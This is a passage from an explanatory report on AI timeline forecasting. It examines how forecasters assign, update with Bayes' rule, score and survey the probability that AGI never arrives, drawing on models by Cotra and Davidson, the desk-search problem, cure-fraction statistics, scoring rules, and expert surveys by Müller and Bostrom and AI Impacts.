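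An AI passes Samotsvety's Turing test if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least a third of the human participants. The group pointed out that judges might still recognise an AI long after it had become very capable and economically valuable. An AI could do most human work and still fail the test indefinitely because of some harmless oddity in its conversation. Samotsvety asked its forecasters to follow the spirit of the definition, which makes this outcome less likely but leaves more to personal judgement.

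An exact threshold may never be met even if AI becomes able to do the work it was meant to describe. Lifland and Jurkovic define a superhuman coder as a system that would let a company use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as the best of those engineers. A company might automate its coding without ever meeting this definition, for example by using fewer and more expensive agents. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey depends on agreement among its panel, so its threshold could also go unmet because the experts keep disagreeing.

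This part of q has little to do with technology. A forecaster can often reduce it by choosing a clearer definition, and should state whatever remains separately, because readers may otherwise mistake doubts about the test for doubts about what machines will be able to do.

### What a model leaves out

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) explicitly allowed for the possibility that her model was wrong. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used six hypotheses to estimate how much computation it would take to train TAI with the methods of 2020. They range from the computation a human brain performs by adulthood to all the computation animal brains performed over evolutionary history. She gave the six hypotheses a combined probability of 90% and left 10% for the possibility that training would take more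 computation than even the evolutionary hypothesis implies.

Cotra thought that 25% was also defensible but could not see how anyone would defend 50% or more. Machine learning had already produced some abilities with far less computation than evolution used. By her estimate, training AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, took less computation than evolution performed in one second. Natural selection is also wasteful, because its populations are larger than the task requires and its signals of fitness are noisy.

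Cotra's calculation assumes that transformative AI does not arrive this century in the cases covered by her 10%, an assumption she describes as somewhat conservative. Her curve therefore cannot exceed 90% by 2100. The 10% is not her q, because it includes arrival in, say, 2130 as well as "never". It also applies to the methods of 2020, and better algorithms could later bring the requirement within reach.

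Forecasters often depart from a model's dates for reasons the model leaves out. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave later overall dates for transformative AI than Cotra's model produced from their own inputs. In *Updating my AI timelines*, a forecaster allows for coordinated delays, unrelated catastrophes and a 15% chance of being "fundamentally wrong". If none of these applied, the forecaster would weakly bet on transformative AI before 2039. Being fundamentally wrong could mean that transformative AI never comes or that it comes in 2150. Forecasters who make such allowances rarely state how much of the probability belongs to "never".

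Progress in a forecasting model can be very slow and still leave no probability for "never". Lifland and Jurkovic extrapolate the length of coding tasks, measured in human working time, that AI systems complete with 80% reliability. They start from 15 minutes in early 2025, with a doubling time of 4.5 months. Each gives 10% probability to a slowing case, in which every doubling takes 10% longer than the one before. In that case n doublings take 45 × (1.1ⁿ − 1) months, which is finite however high the target. Lifland's central estimate of the task length required for a superhuman coder was ten working years, which is 16.3 doublings from the start. Reaching it takes about 6 years if the doubling time stays constant and about 14 in the slowing case. Even the top of his range, 1,200 working years, takes only about 30 years in the slowing case. These figures leave out any speed-up from AI's own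 contribution to research.

The outcome is different if progress levels off below the target. For example, a task length that approaches five working years but never exceeds it will not reach ten. Lifland and Jurkovic use a curve that levels off for scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. They treat the highest achievable score as uncertain, with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.25, and count the benchmark as saturated at 1.5. If the highest achievable score is normally distributed, it has about a 2.3% chance of being below 1.5, in which case the benchmark never saturates. Their final forecasts replace this curve with a lognormal distribution of dates, which always reaches 100% and so leaves out the 2.3% chance of never.

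The same contrast appears in a model by Tom Davidson, which Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains. The model treats each year as a trial with an unknown but fixed chance of producing AGI, and each failure lowers the estimate of that chance. If the estimate starts at 1 in 100, it falls to 1 in 200 after 100 failures. AGI is then 50% likely within 99 years of the start and 90% likely within 891, and the probability keeps rising towards 100%. Davidson also tried including some chance that AGI is impossible. Epoch AI reports that his extensions, including this one, mostly had little effect on the results, which were mainly for dates up to 2100. But any chance that AGI is impossible puts the long-run limit below 100%, even if it barely changes the forecast for this century.

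### How large q should be

The case for a q near zero is that the human brain shows that matter can produce general intelligence, and that the future is long. A slow research programme, a failed method or a ban that is later repealed only postpones arrival, so "never" requires an obstacle that lasts forever. Guerzhoy's reply to van Rooij and colleagues removes one proposed obstacle, and Landgrebe and Smith have not shown that the obstacle they propose applies to every way of building a machine.

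These points justify a low probability of impossibility, perhaps a few percent, but they don't make q negligible, because a long future also gives catastrophes more time to happen. As the two-hazard model shows, q then depends on how likely AGI is in any given year compared with a catastrophe that would prevent it.

| Arrival hazard per year | q if the stop hazard is 0.1% | q if it is 0.5% | q if it is 1% |
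|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 33% | 50% |
| 5% | 2% | 9% | 17% |
| 20% | 0.5% | 2.4% | 5% |

A forecaster who expects AGI within a few years can reasonably put this part of q at one or two percent, unless they think, like F6, that much of the danger comes from the approach of AGI. The same view of catastrophic risk implies a much larger q for someone who expects a long wait.

The other sources of q can be combined with this one, but adding their probabilities counts some futures twice. If there is a 4% chance that AGI is impossible or out of reach, a 2% chance of a permanent ban starting now, and a 9.1% chance that a catastrophe comes first if neither applies, q is 1 − 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.909, or about 14.5%. That is a moderate answer for a forecaster with an arrival hazard of 5% a year. A q of 50% would need much stronger support, either a convincing argument that machines cannot reach the milestone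 or an annual risk of a permanent stop nearly as high as the annual chance of arrival. But with an arrival hazard of 1% a year and a stop hazard of 0.5%, q is already 33% even for a forecaster who has no doubt that AGI is possible.

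## How "never" should be updated and scored while the milestone has not arrived

A forecaster who gives "never" a probability q should raise q as years pass without AGI, because "never" takes up a growing share of the futures that remain, as in the earlier count of 1,000 imagined futures.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. At the start, "never" has probability q, and the probability that AGI does come but takes longer than t years is (1 − q) × (1 − G(t)), where G is the distribution of dates given arrival. After t years without AGI, only these two kinds of future are still possible, so the new never probability is

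q / [q + (1 − q)(1 − G(t))]

The part in square brackets equals 1 − F(t), the original probability of no arrival by date t, so the updated probability of "never" is q divided by 1 − F(t). The forecaster in this report's first table has a q of 15% and gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2040. If it hasn't arrived by then, the probability of "never" should rise to 0.15/0.5, or 30%. If AGI still hasn't arrived, that probability should reach 50% at the end of 2060 and 75% at the end of 2100.

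This forecaster can foresee the rise without raising q today. There is a 50% chance that AGI arrives by 2040, which would reduce the probability of "never" to zero, and a 50% chance that it doesn't, which would raise that probability to 30%. The average is 15%, the current value.

The dates change along with q. On the ten-year curve used earlier, with q starting at 20%, the update works out as follows.

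| Years without AGI | Never probability | Median further wait, in years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 14.2 |
| 10 | 33% | 20.0 |
| 20 | 50% | none |
| 30 | 67% | none |

After 20 years, this forecaster thinks AGI is as likely never to arrive as to arrive, so their forecast no longer has a median arrival date. Their view of timing has not changed, because they still think that AGI, if it does arrive, has a 50% chance of arriving within the next ten years.

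The formula assumes that the forecaster has learned only that AGI has not arrived, which is often false when part of q comes from catastrophe. Samotsvety's F1 had a q of 10% to 20% and gave AGI a 50% chance by 2034, so the formula would put F1's "never" at 20% to 40% if 2034 passes without AGI. But some of that probability comes from futures in which the catastrophe has already happened by then, and F1 would know whether it had.

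In the two-hazard model, with an arrival hazard of 5% a year and a stop hazard of 0.5%, the formula raises "never" from 9% to 34% after 30 years without AGI. A forecaster who can also see that no stop has occurred should stay at 9%, because AGI is still ten times as likely as a stop to come next. No visible event would reveal that AGI is impossible, so a 5% chance of impossibility would rise to 19% over the same 30 years. Forecasters should therefore update each source of q separately.

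### The letter in the desk

Falk, Lipson and Konold studied how people handle this kind of update in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (1994). They asked people to imagine looking for a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk and a 20% chance of being somewhere else. If the letter is in the desk, it is equally likely to be in any of the eight drawers. The searcher opens the drawers one at a time and finds nothing.

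| Empty drawers so far | Chance that the letter is in the desk | Chance that it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

One student found these numbers easily by treating the 20% chance that the letter is elsewhere as two extra places the searcher can't look, which makes ten equally likely places. After the searcher finds four drawers empty, six places remain and four of them are drawers, so the letter is in the desk with probability 4/6 and in the next drawer with probability 1/6.

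Most people found the problem much harder. Falk and colleagues gave 61 undergraduates and senior high-school students two problems each, one about the desk and one about a bus that might have stopped running for the night. Thirty-five recognised that the overall chance falls and 27 that the chance for the next step rises, but only 12 recognised both. Nobody who had to give numbers got all three right for either question.

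About two-thirds of the answers held fixed a probability that should have changed. Some people kept the chance that the letter was in the desk at 80% throughout. Others kept the chance that it was in each unopened drawer at 10%, so they lowered the chance for the whole desk by ten percentage points with every empty drawer.

Timeline forecasters can make either mistake. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2040, the forecaster with a ceiling of 85% might still give it an 85% chance of ever arriving. Or they might subtract the 50% they had assigned to the years up to then, which leaves 35%. The correct probability is 35% divided by the remaining 50%, or 70%.

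A more concrete description helped. When the researchers redrew the desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, 44% of 109 students answered correctly about the desk as a whole and 67% about the next drawer. None of them then solved the bus problem, which has the same structure.

The chance that the next drawer holds the letter rises with each empty drawer, whereas the yearly hazard in the ten-year example falls. The searcher never opens the same drawer twice, so if the letter is in the desk, fewer drawers could hold it. Falk and colleagues also considered a professor who forgets which drawers she has tried. In her case, the chance that the letter is in the desk and the chance that her next search finds it both fall. After eight failed random searches, they are 58% and 7%. AI research partly resembles both searches, because researchers remember which methods failed but don't know how many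 there are to try.

### The same calculation for AI

In 2011, a commenter on the forum LessWrong applied the desk problem to AI, in a discussion titled *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?* The commenter supposed that AI had a 90% chance of ever being created, with its arrival spread evenly over the years from 2000 to 2100. By 2011, after eleven empty "drawers", or years without AI, the chance that it would ever be created had fallen only to 89%. If AI still has not arrived, the chance is about 82% in 2050 and 47% in 2090. It then falls faster, to 15% in 2098 and zero in 2100.

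The commenter used this to answer people who mock old predictions of AI. A missed date should only slightly weaken the belief that AI is possible, unless the forecaster had been confident that it would come early.

The commenter then tried two normal curves centred on 2050, an exponential curve with a mean wait of 50 years, and a model in which AI needs five breakthroughs in succession, which together take a mean of 50 years. The table applies the commenter's formulas to the same four years, always starting from 90%.

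| How arrival is spread | No AI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2070 | By 2090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over 2000–2100 | 86% | 82% | 73% | 47% |
| Normal, standard deviation 10 years | 90% | 82% | 17% | 0.03% |
| Normal, standard deviation 17 years | 89% | 82% | 52% | 8% |
| Exponential | 83% | 77% | 69% | 60% |
| Five breakthroughs | 88% | 80% | 61% | 33% |

The curves nearly agree in 2050 because roughly half of each curve's arrivals fall before then, or somewhat more for the exponential. The update depends only on the share of arrivals still to come, 1 − G(t), because it divides the odds of "never" by that share. By 2070 the narrow normal curve has 2.3% of its arrivals left, so the odds of "never" have grown 44-fold, while the exponential curve has 25% left and the odds have grown fourfold.

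A forecaster who is very sure of the timing can therefore become very sure of "never" if the date passes. This is usually a mistake, because the curve itself may have been wrong. Some doubt about the curve's shape at the start helps prevent it. If the forecaster had split the 90% equally between the narrow normal curve and the exponential one, the chance that AI ever arrives would be 55% by 2070 instead of 17%, and nearly all of it would belong to the exponential curve.

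The wider normal curve also shows how easily percentiles conditional on arrival get confused with unconditional ones. The commenter took the curve from a survey whose median answers were 2028 for a 10% chance and 2050 for a 50% chance, then noticed that these were apparently unconditional. With a ceiling of 90%, the curve given arrival should reach 11% in 2028 and 56% in 2050.

### What the wait alone leaves out

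All these calculations use only one fact about each year, that AI did not arrive. Other participants in the LessWrong discussion objected that their estimates would depend on what researchers had found in the meantime. One would lower the probability if an unforeseen obstacle appeared, but saw no reason to lower it during steady progress without major new barriers.

Bayes' rule can also take progress into account. Under the even spread, the odds of "never" in 2050 are 10 to 45. Suppose the progress seen by then is four times as likely if AI eventually arrives as if it never does. The odds then fall to 10 to 180, and "never" drops from 18% to about 5%, below its starting value of 10%. So a forecaster can reasonably lower q during a long wait, but only if the progress justifies it.

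Estimating the factor of four is the hard part, because progress is much stronger evidence against some sources of "never" than against others. If a system masters a task sceptics had called impossible, that is strong evidence against their argument but little evidence that governments won't impose a lasting ban, and it may even make a ban more likely.

### Laplace's rule and the missing "impossible"

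Forecasters who distrust their own curves sometimes start from the rule of succession, which needs almost no information. Pierre-Simon Laplace devised it for the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Applied to AI, it treats each year of research as a trial, as Davidson's model does, but it starts by assuming that every chance of success from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n failures in a row, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2). Epoch AI counts 65 failed years from the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which began the field, to 2021. The rule then gives AGI a 1/67 chance, or about 1.5%, of arriving in 2022.

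Under this rule the chance of n failures in a row is 1/(n + 1), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The rule therefore implies that AGI is certain to arrive eventually, even after ten thousand years of failure, because the equal spread over p gives probability to values close to zero but none to zero itself. Bayes' rule can't raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero, so anyone who wants to allow for AGI being impossible has to give that hypothesis some probability at the start.

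The rule is also far too optimistic about the early years. Following it, people at Dartmouth would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten. If they had counted months as trials instead of years, the ten-year probability would have been 99%.

Davidson's model, which starts with a lower chance of success, deals with both problems. In the full report, *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, published by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, he uses past research efforts to choose the chance of success in the first year. He favours values between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and his central choice is 1 in 300. He also tests a version in which "AGI is impossible" has a 20% probability in 1956 and becomes more probable with every failed year.

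| Chance of AGI in the first year, if possible | "Impossible" in 2020, starting from 20% | AGI by 2036, no weight on "impossible" | AGI by 2036, 20% initial weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 21% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 300 | 23% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 29% | 8.9% | 6.3% |
| 1 in 50 | 37% | 12% | 7.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 18% | 5.9% |

In the last column, someone who gave AGI a 1 in 10 chance in the first year ends up with a lower forecast for 2036 than someone who started at 1 in 50, because six decades of failure should surprise them so much that "impossible" becomes the better explanation. With Laplace's starting chance of one half, the probability of "impossible" would have reached about 94% by 2020. Davidson considers such large updates implausible and a strong reason to choose a first-year chance below 1 in 20. His final weighting gives "impossible" a probability of about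 10% at the start.

The main objection to the model is that it gives every trial the same chance of success. Inventors usually have almost no chance until the parts they need exist, and then their chances rise quickly. If AGI is possible but nobody could have built it in 1965, the failure to build it that year is almost no evidence that it is impossible. Epoch AI's list of the model's weaknesses includes the constant chance and the fact that the model ignores how close present systems are to AGI.

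Davidson answers with a variant in which AGI requires several independent achievements, so the yearly chance starts very low, climbs and later declines slowly. If the chance of AGI in the first hundred years stays the same, his central forecast for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred. This is a reasonable defence of the 2036 forecast, but the objection is stronger against the update on "impossible". If the useful trials began only in 2000, then with a first-year chance of 1 in 100, the probability of "impossible" would rise from 20% to 23% by 2020, instead of 29%. Whether AGI requires several achievements or the useful trials began late, the early decades of AI research are weak evidence for "never".

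Davidson left the achievements of AI research out of his model so that it could provide a starting estimate to update with other evidence. His 2021 estimates are therefore a poor guide to what anyone should believe now, but his method is still useful. A forecaster has to choose a starting probability that AGI is impossible. How much that probability should rise as time passes without AGI depends on how soon they expected AGI to arrive if it was possible.

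### "Never" or just very late

If AI forecasters disagree about the starting weight, more data may not settle the matter. Medical statisticians have studied this problem in detail, and their work suggests that the data available for AI may be inadequate.

*Estimand-based Inference in Presence of Long-Term Survivors* (2024) explains that researchers can estimate the cured share of patients without assuming a particular curve only if the study runs long enough to catch even the latest relapses. If it stops too soon, they count patients who would relapse later as cured and overestimate the share.

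Maller and Zhou set out this condition, called sufficient follow-up, in the early 1990s and proposed a test for it. Their test uses the gap between the last relapse and the end of the longest follow-up. A long gap with no relapses suggests that few are still to come. The question was still open in 2023, when Maller, Resnick and Shemehsavar worked out exactly how one such test statistic behaves in finite samples (*Finite sample and asymptotic distributions of a statistic for sufficient follow-up*).

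The strict condition requires a latest possible relapse time, which few diseases have. Yuen and Musta (2024) therefore relax it in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction*. They consider follow-up sufficient if the chance of an event after the study ends is below a small threshold, such as 1%.

For AGI, even the relaxed condition would take a very long time to meet. On the ten-year curve, 99% of eventual arrivals come within 66 years. On the long-tailed curve G(t) = t/(t + 10), which has the same median, reaching 99% takes 990 years. Nobody can tell from the wait itself which curve is right. Maller and Zhou's test doesn't help either, because it measures time since the last event, and AGI has no earlier arrivals to measure from.

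Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance, spread along the ten-year curve, and gives "never" the other 40%. Another agrees about the 60% but thinks that in the remaining cases AGI will come after the year 2300. The first has a q of 40% and the second a q of zero, but they give the same probability to AGI arriving by any given date before 2300. Whether and when AGI arrives before then therefore can't favour either forecast. Until then, the forecasters can settle their disagreement only by arguing about obstacles, mechanisms and the sources of q.

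### Scoring forecasts year by year

The same difficulty limits the credit forecasters can earn for predicting "never", because the milestone's arrival would refute the prediction but no amount of waiting can confirm it. Even a convincing proof that the milestone is impossible would address only one of the reasons it might never arrive.

People who run forecasting contests usually score yes/no questions with a deadline, such as "Will AGI arrive by the end of 2035?" The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0, and lower is better. A forecast of 40% scores 0.16 if AGI does not arrive by then and 0.36 if it does. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and higher is better. The same forecast scores ln 0.6, or −0.51, if AGI does not arrive by then and ln 0.4, or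 −0.92, if it does.

Both scores are proper, which means forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. For the Brier score, if someone believes the probability is p and reports r, the expected score is (r − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is smallest when r equals p.

Brier and logarithmic scores penalize extreme forecasts very differently. If one forecaster gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving by a certain date, another gives it 0.1%, and it arrives by then, their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9. Someone who was certain that AGI is impossible gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, but a logarithmic score of minus infinity.

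Neither score can detect a ceiling before the forecasts diverge. Consider two invented forecasters.

| Chance of AGI by the end of | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | 10% |
| 2031 | 25% | 25% |
| 2035 | 40% | 40% |
| 2060 | 55% | 80% |
| Ever | 60% | 95% |

If A's and B's curves agree on every date up to 2035, the two earn identical scores until then, whether AGI comes in 2029 or not at all. If it has not come by the end of 2035, then by the updating formula A should put "never" at 67% and B should put it at 8%. Their records up to that point give no reason to prefer either of them, despite this large disagreement.

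A and B do get different scores on the question for 2060. A has the better Brier score if AGI has not arrived by then (0.30 compared with 0.64), and B has the better score if it has (0.04 compared with 0.20). But these scores only measure how well each of them forecast whether AGI would arrive by 2060. A third forecaster who agreed with A on every date until 2060, but expected AGI in the 2080s and so had a much smaller q, would get the same score as A.

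The question of whether AGI will ever arrive can in practice only close with a yes, so forecasters who want a good score should answer 100% whatever they believe. A league table also favours high forecasts if it counts long-range questions as soon as they close. By 2040, a question about AGI by 2100 could already have closed with a yes, but it could not close with a no until 2100. Organisers can avoid this bias in the table by setting each question's scoring date in advance and counting the question only on that date, whatever the answer.

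### Scoring a whole curve before the wait is over

A forecaster who gives a full distribution of dates should be scored on all of it. If AGI arrives, the logarithmic score uses the probability that the forecaster gave to the period in which it arrived. If AGI has not arrived by the scoring date t, its arrival time is censored, meaning that it is known only to be later than t. The score is then ln(1 − F(t)), the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to AGI not arriving by t. That probability covers both later arrival and "never". The forecasting platform Metaculus also pools probability beyond a question's range.

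The forecaster in the first table gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving in 2027–2030 and a 25% chance of arriving in 2031–2040. The score is ln 0.25, or −1.39, if AGI arrives in 2031–2040, and ln 0.5, or −0.69, if it has not arrived by the end of 2040.

The same score can be added up period by period. This forecaster's hazard was 25% for the first period and 33% for the second. If AGI doesn't arrive in the first period, the forecaster scores ln 0.75, or −0.29, and if it doesn't arrive in the second, ln 0.67, or −0.41. The sum is −0.69 again. A scorer can therefore publish results every few years without rewarding anyone twice for the same evidence, provided that the scoring dates don't depend on how near AGI seems.

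The other common choice is the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores for the question "Has AGI arrived by this date?" over every date in a range. "Never" needs no special treatment, since the forecaster's cumulative probability can level off at any value, but the range must have an end. If AGI arrives and the forecaster had a q of 20%, every later year adds at least 0.2², or 0.04, to the score, so the total over an endless range is infinite. With a fixed last date, the score is finite and still proper. Before that date, a scorer can add up the years already past and leave the remaining years unscored.

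Medical researchers need extra corrections because patients leave a study at different times and for different reasons. An AI forecast normally has one scoring date for everyone, so the calculation is simpler. The exception is a catastrophe that ends AI research and leaves nobody to keep score. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving by 2100 and such a catastrophe a 20% chance of coming first. The question will be scored only if the catastrophe doesn't happen, which has an 80% chance, and the probability of AGI in that case is 70/80, or 87.5%. The forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by reporting 87.5%, even though they believe 70%. F1 and F6 doubted that AGI would arrive because they thought a catastrophe like this might come first, and even a proper score would have given them a reason to leave that doubt out of their forecasts.

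## How surveys and forecasting platforms record "never"

In 2006, the organisers of AI@50, a conference of AI researchers at Dartmouth College, put multiple-choice questions to the audience. One question was when machines would first be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who voted, 50 (41%) chose "never". The organisers did not publish the results, but Müller and Bostrom (2016) obtained some of them and printed them in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, including the results of two similar questions from the same day.

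| What the audience was dating | Votes | Within 50 years | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 123 | 19% | 41% | 41% |
| People understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought | 89 | 49% | 29% | 21% |
| People understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought | 110 | 46% | 40% | 14% |

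The share choosing "never" fell from 41% to 14% as the question changed. The first question was the most demanding, because anyone who thought machines could never simulate even one aspect of intelligence would have to answer "never".

The 41% is a share of voters, not a probability. Someone 51% sure of "never" and someone 99% sure would have cast the same vote. If people chose "never" exactly when they thought it more likely than not, the average never probability among voters could have been anywhere from about 20% to 70%. If they chose whichever of the five options seemed most likely, someone could have voted "never" with a q of only 30%. The format separates "never" from late arrival, but it doesn't record the probabilities voters gave to the options they didn't choose.

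Pollsters still offer this kind of answer. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Of these, 22.3% answered that AGI already exists, and 3.9% (four people) answered that it cannot be achieved. The latter option is narrower than "never", because a researcher who thought AGI was achievable but expected a permanent ban or a catastrophe to prevent it could not truthfully choose it. This poll and the earlier one also differed in their respondents and definitions, so the drop from 41% to 3.9% doesn't measure a change of opinion.

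### A "never" box beside each percentile

Müller and Bostrom's own survey, from 2012 and 2013, came much closer to recording probabilities. They invited 549 people from four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. They counted 170 responses from somewhat fewer people, because a few belonged to more than one group and were counted once in each.

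Müller and Bostrom asked about HLMI, which they defined as a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They asked respondents for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, under the same assumption about science that Grace and colleagues later used. For each probability, respondents chose a year from 2012 to 5000 or ticked a box marked "never".

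Two responses had "never" at the 10% level, 7 at the 50% level and 28 at the 90% level. A probability that never reaches 10% can't reach 50% or 90% either, so a consistent respondent who ticked "never" at one level would also tick it at every higher level. If everyone was consistent and answered at all three levels, the ticks group the responses by how high their probability ever gets.

| Answers at 10%, 50% and 90% | Responses | Never probability |
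|---|---|---|
| Never, never, never | 2 | 90% or more |
| Year, never, never | 5 | 50% to 90% |
| Year, year, never | 21 | 10% to 50% |
| Year, year, year | 142 | 10% or less |

Three-quarters of those who ticked "never" at the 90% level had therefore named a year by which they gave HLMI a 50% chance. The average probability of "never" is about 4% using the lowest value in each row and about 18% using the highest. The range is wide because the ticked boxes show only that each person's q lies between two levels. Because of the assumption clause, these averages also leave out most of the catastrophes that worried F1 and F6.

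Another question in the same questionnaire gives a very different count of sceptics. Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, and 17.8% of respondents, about 30 people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Anyone who meant this literally should have ticked "never" even at the 10% level, but only two people did. Some of the others may have meant only that none of the listed methods would work. The "never" boxes beside the percentiles are better evidence because each one refers to a stated probability.

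In the later questions about superintelligence, respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point. Their median answer, a 75% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI, therefore excludes the possibility that HLMI never exists.

### Putting the "never" answers back

Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages, according to a note beside the results. The published medians are 2022 for a 10% chance of HLMI, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. These medians include only responses that gave a year, and about one in six responses at the 90% level did not.

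A median depends only on the order of the answers, so we can restore "never" by ranking it after every year, including 5000. If all 170 responses included an answer at the 90% level, then 142 gave a year, with a median of 2075, and 28 said "never". The corrected median falls between the 85th and 86th of the 170 answers, at about the 60th percentile of the years given.

| Level | "Never" answers | Years given, if all 170 answered | Published median | Position of the corrected median among the years given |
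|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 168 | 2022 | 51st percentile |
| 50% | 7 | 163 | 2040 | 52nd percentile |
| 90% | 28 | 142 | 2075 | 60th percentile |

If v is the share of answers that are "never", the corrected median is the 0.5/(1 − v) quantile of the years given. Dividing by 1 − q in the same way finds an unconditional percentile from one person's forecast given arrival, where q is that person's probability of "never" rather than a share of people.

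The result depends on how many people answered at each level. If 20 of the 170 had left the 90% level blank, there would be 122 years and 28 "never" answers, and the corrected median would be at the 62nd percentile of the years. The corrected date also depends on how the individual answers are spread, which the table doesn't show. People tend to choose round years, so the 60th percentile could be much later than 2075 or barely later. Müller and Bostrom published their raw data, so anyone who needs the date can find it there.

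Counting the respondents who answered "never" affects the upper percentiles more than the median. For example, there is no year by which 85% of respondents would consider HLMI 90% likely, because only 83.5% named any year for that probability. Calculating the percentile from the named years alone would wrongly produce one.

A mean cannot include answers of "never", and very late years also distort it. The mean year at the 90% level was 2183, more than a century after the median. Among the 26 responses from the Greek association, one answer of 5000 instead of 2093 (the group's median) would have raised the group's mean by 112 years.

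Readers can easily miss the "never" answers. Müller and Bostrom conclude that experts think AI will "very likely (with 90% probability)" reach human ability by 2075. AI Impacts' summary of the survey, *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, lists the medians without the "never" counts, so its readers can't tell that some respondents answered "never" instead of giving a year for 90% probability.

The people most inclined to answer "never" may also be the least willing to take part in a survey. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for his criticism of AI and a keynote speaker at one of the conferences, refused to answer what he called "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 other people who hadn't replied, and three did. Two of them expected HLMI earlier than the median for their group and one expected it later. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expected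 later dates, but acknowledged that three answers were too few for a confident judgement.

Of the 549 people invited, 379 did not respond, and their answers could have changed the result substantially. If a third of them would have ticked "never" at the 90% level, the overall share would have been 28% instead of 16.5%. The corrected median would then have been at about the 70th percentile of the years given, assuming that the other non-respondents would have given years similar to those the respondents gave.

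### Typing any number of years

The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2023), the source of Grace and colleagues' results, used free entry. The half of respondents who got fixed-probability questions typed a number of years into a text field for each probability level, so someone who meant "never" had to express it as a number or leave the field empty.

Adamczewski lists the raw answers for HLMI and for the full automation of labour (when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers). Some of these answers were very large numbers.

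| Probability | HLMI, median years | HLMI, mean years | Full automation, median years | Full automation, mean years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 41 | 40 | 508,000 |
| 50% | 20 | 1,310 | 70 | 784,000 |
| 90% | 50 | 457,000 | 100 | 1,010,000 |

A few very large answers can produce such means. About 390 respondents were asked this version of the full automation question, so four answers of 100 million years would be enough to raise the mean to a million years. Nobody has a serious forecast for a date that far ahead. Respondents who gave such answers may have meant "never" or "so late that the number doesn't matter", or they may not have taken the question seriously.

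The HLMI answers suggest that some respondents did mean "never". The mean is about 350 times as large at the 90% level as at the 50% level, so at least one respondent must have given a far smaller number for 50% than for 90%. Someone who put the probability of HLMI ever arriving between 50% and 90% would answer this way, like the 21 respondents in the earlier survey, but so might someone who expected a very long delay.

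Entering a million years has the same effect on a median as ticking a "never" box, because both answers rank after every realistic date. But some people express their doubt with smaller numbers. At least 15% of respondents gave 500 years or more for a 90% chance of full automation, and an analyst can't tell which of them thought it would ever happen. The median excludes respondents who left the field empty.

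Even when a respondent answers clearly, later analysis can shrink the probability they left for later arrival or "never". In one case that Adamczewski shows, a respondent thought a milestone 90% likely within 150 years. The gamma curve fitted to that person's three answers raised this to 99.98%, which cut the probability of later arrival or "never" from 10% to 0.02%.

The two milestones also differ in which kinds of "never" they include. Grace and colleagues point out that the instruction to assume no major disruption to science came only before the HLMI question. A respondent who feared a catastrophe should therefore have ignored that risk for HLMI but could count it for full automation. Those answering about full automation had also just named an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over, which may have made it easier to think of one that machines would never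 master.

### Probabilities for fixed years

The other half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed periods. Every answer had to lie between 0% and 100%, so nobody had to invent a number for "never".

| Milestone and period | 15th percentile of answers | Median answer | 85th percentile of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI within 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| HLMI within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
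| HLMI within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |
| Full automation within 10 years | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Full automation within 20 years | 0% | 2% | 30% |
| Full automation within 50 years | 0% | 10% | 60% |

In the last row, most of the probability has no date. A respondent who gave the median answer of 10% might have expected full automation in 70 years or never. At least 15% of respondents gave it no chance within 50 years, but some of them may still have thought it certain to come later. Also asking about a much later year, such as 2500, would narrow the possibilities, because someone who answered 60% for that year could put "never" at no more than 40%.

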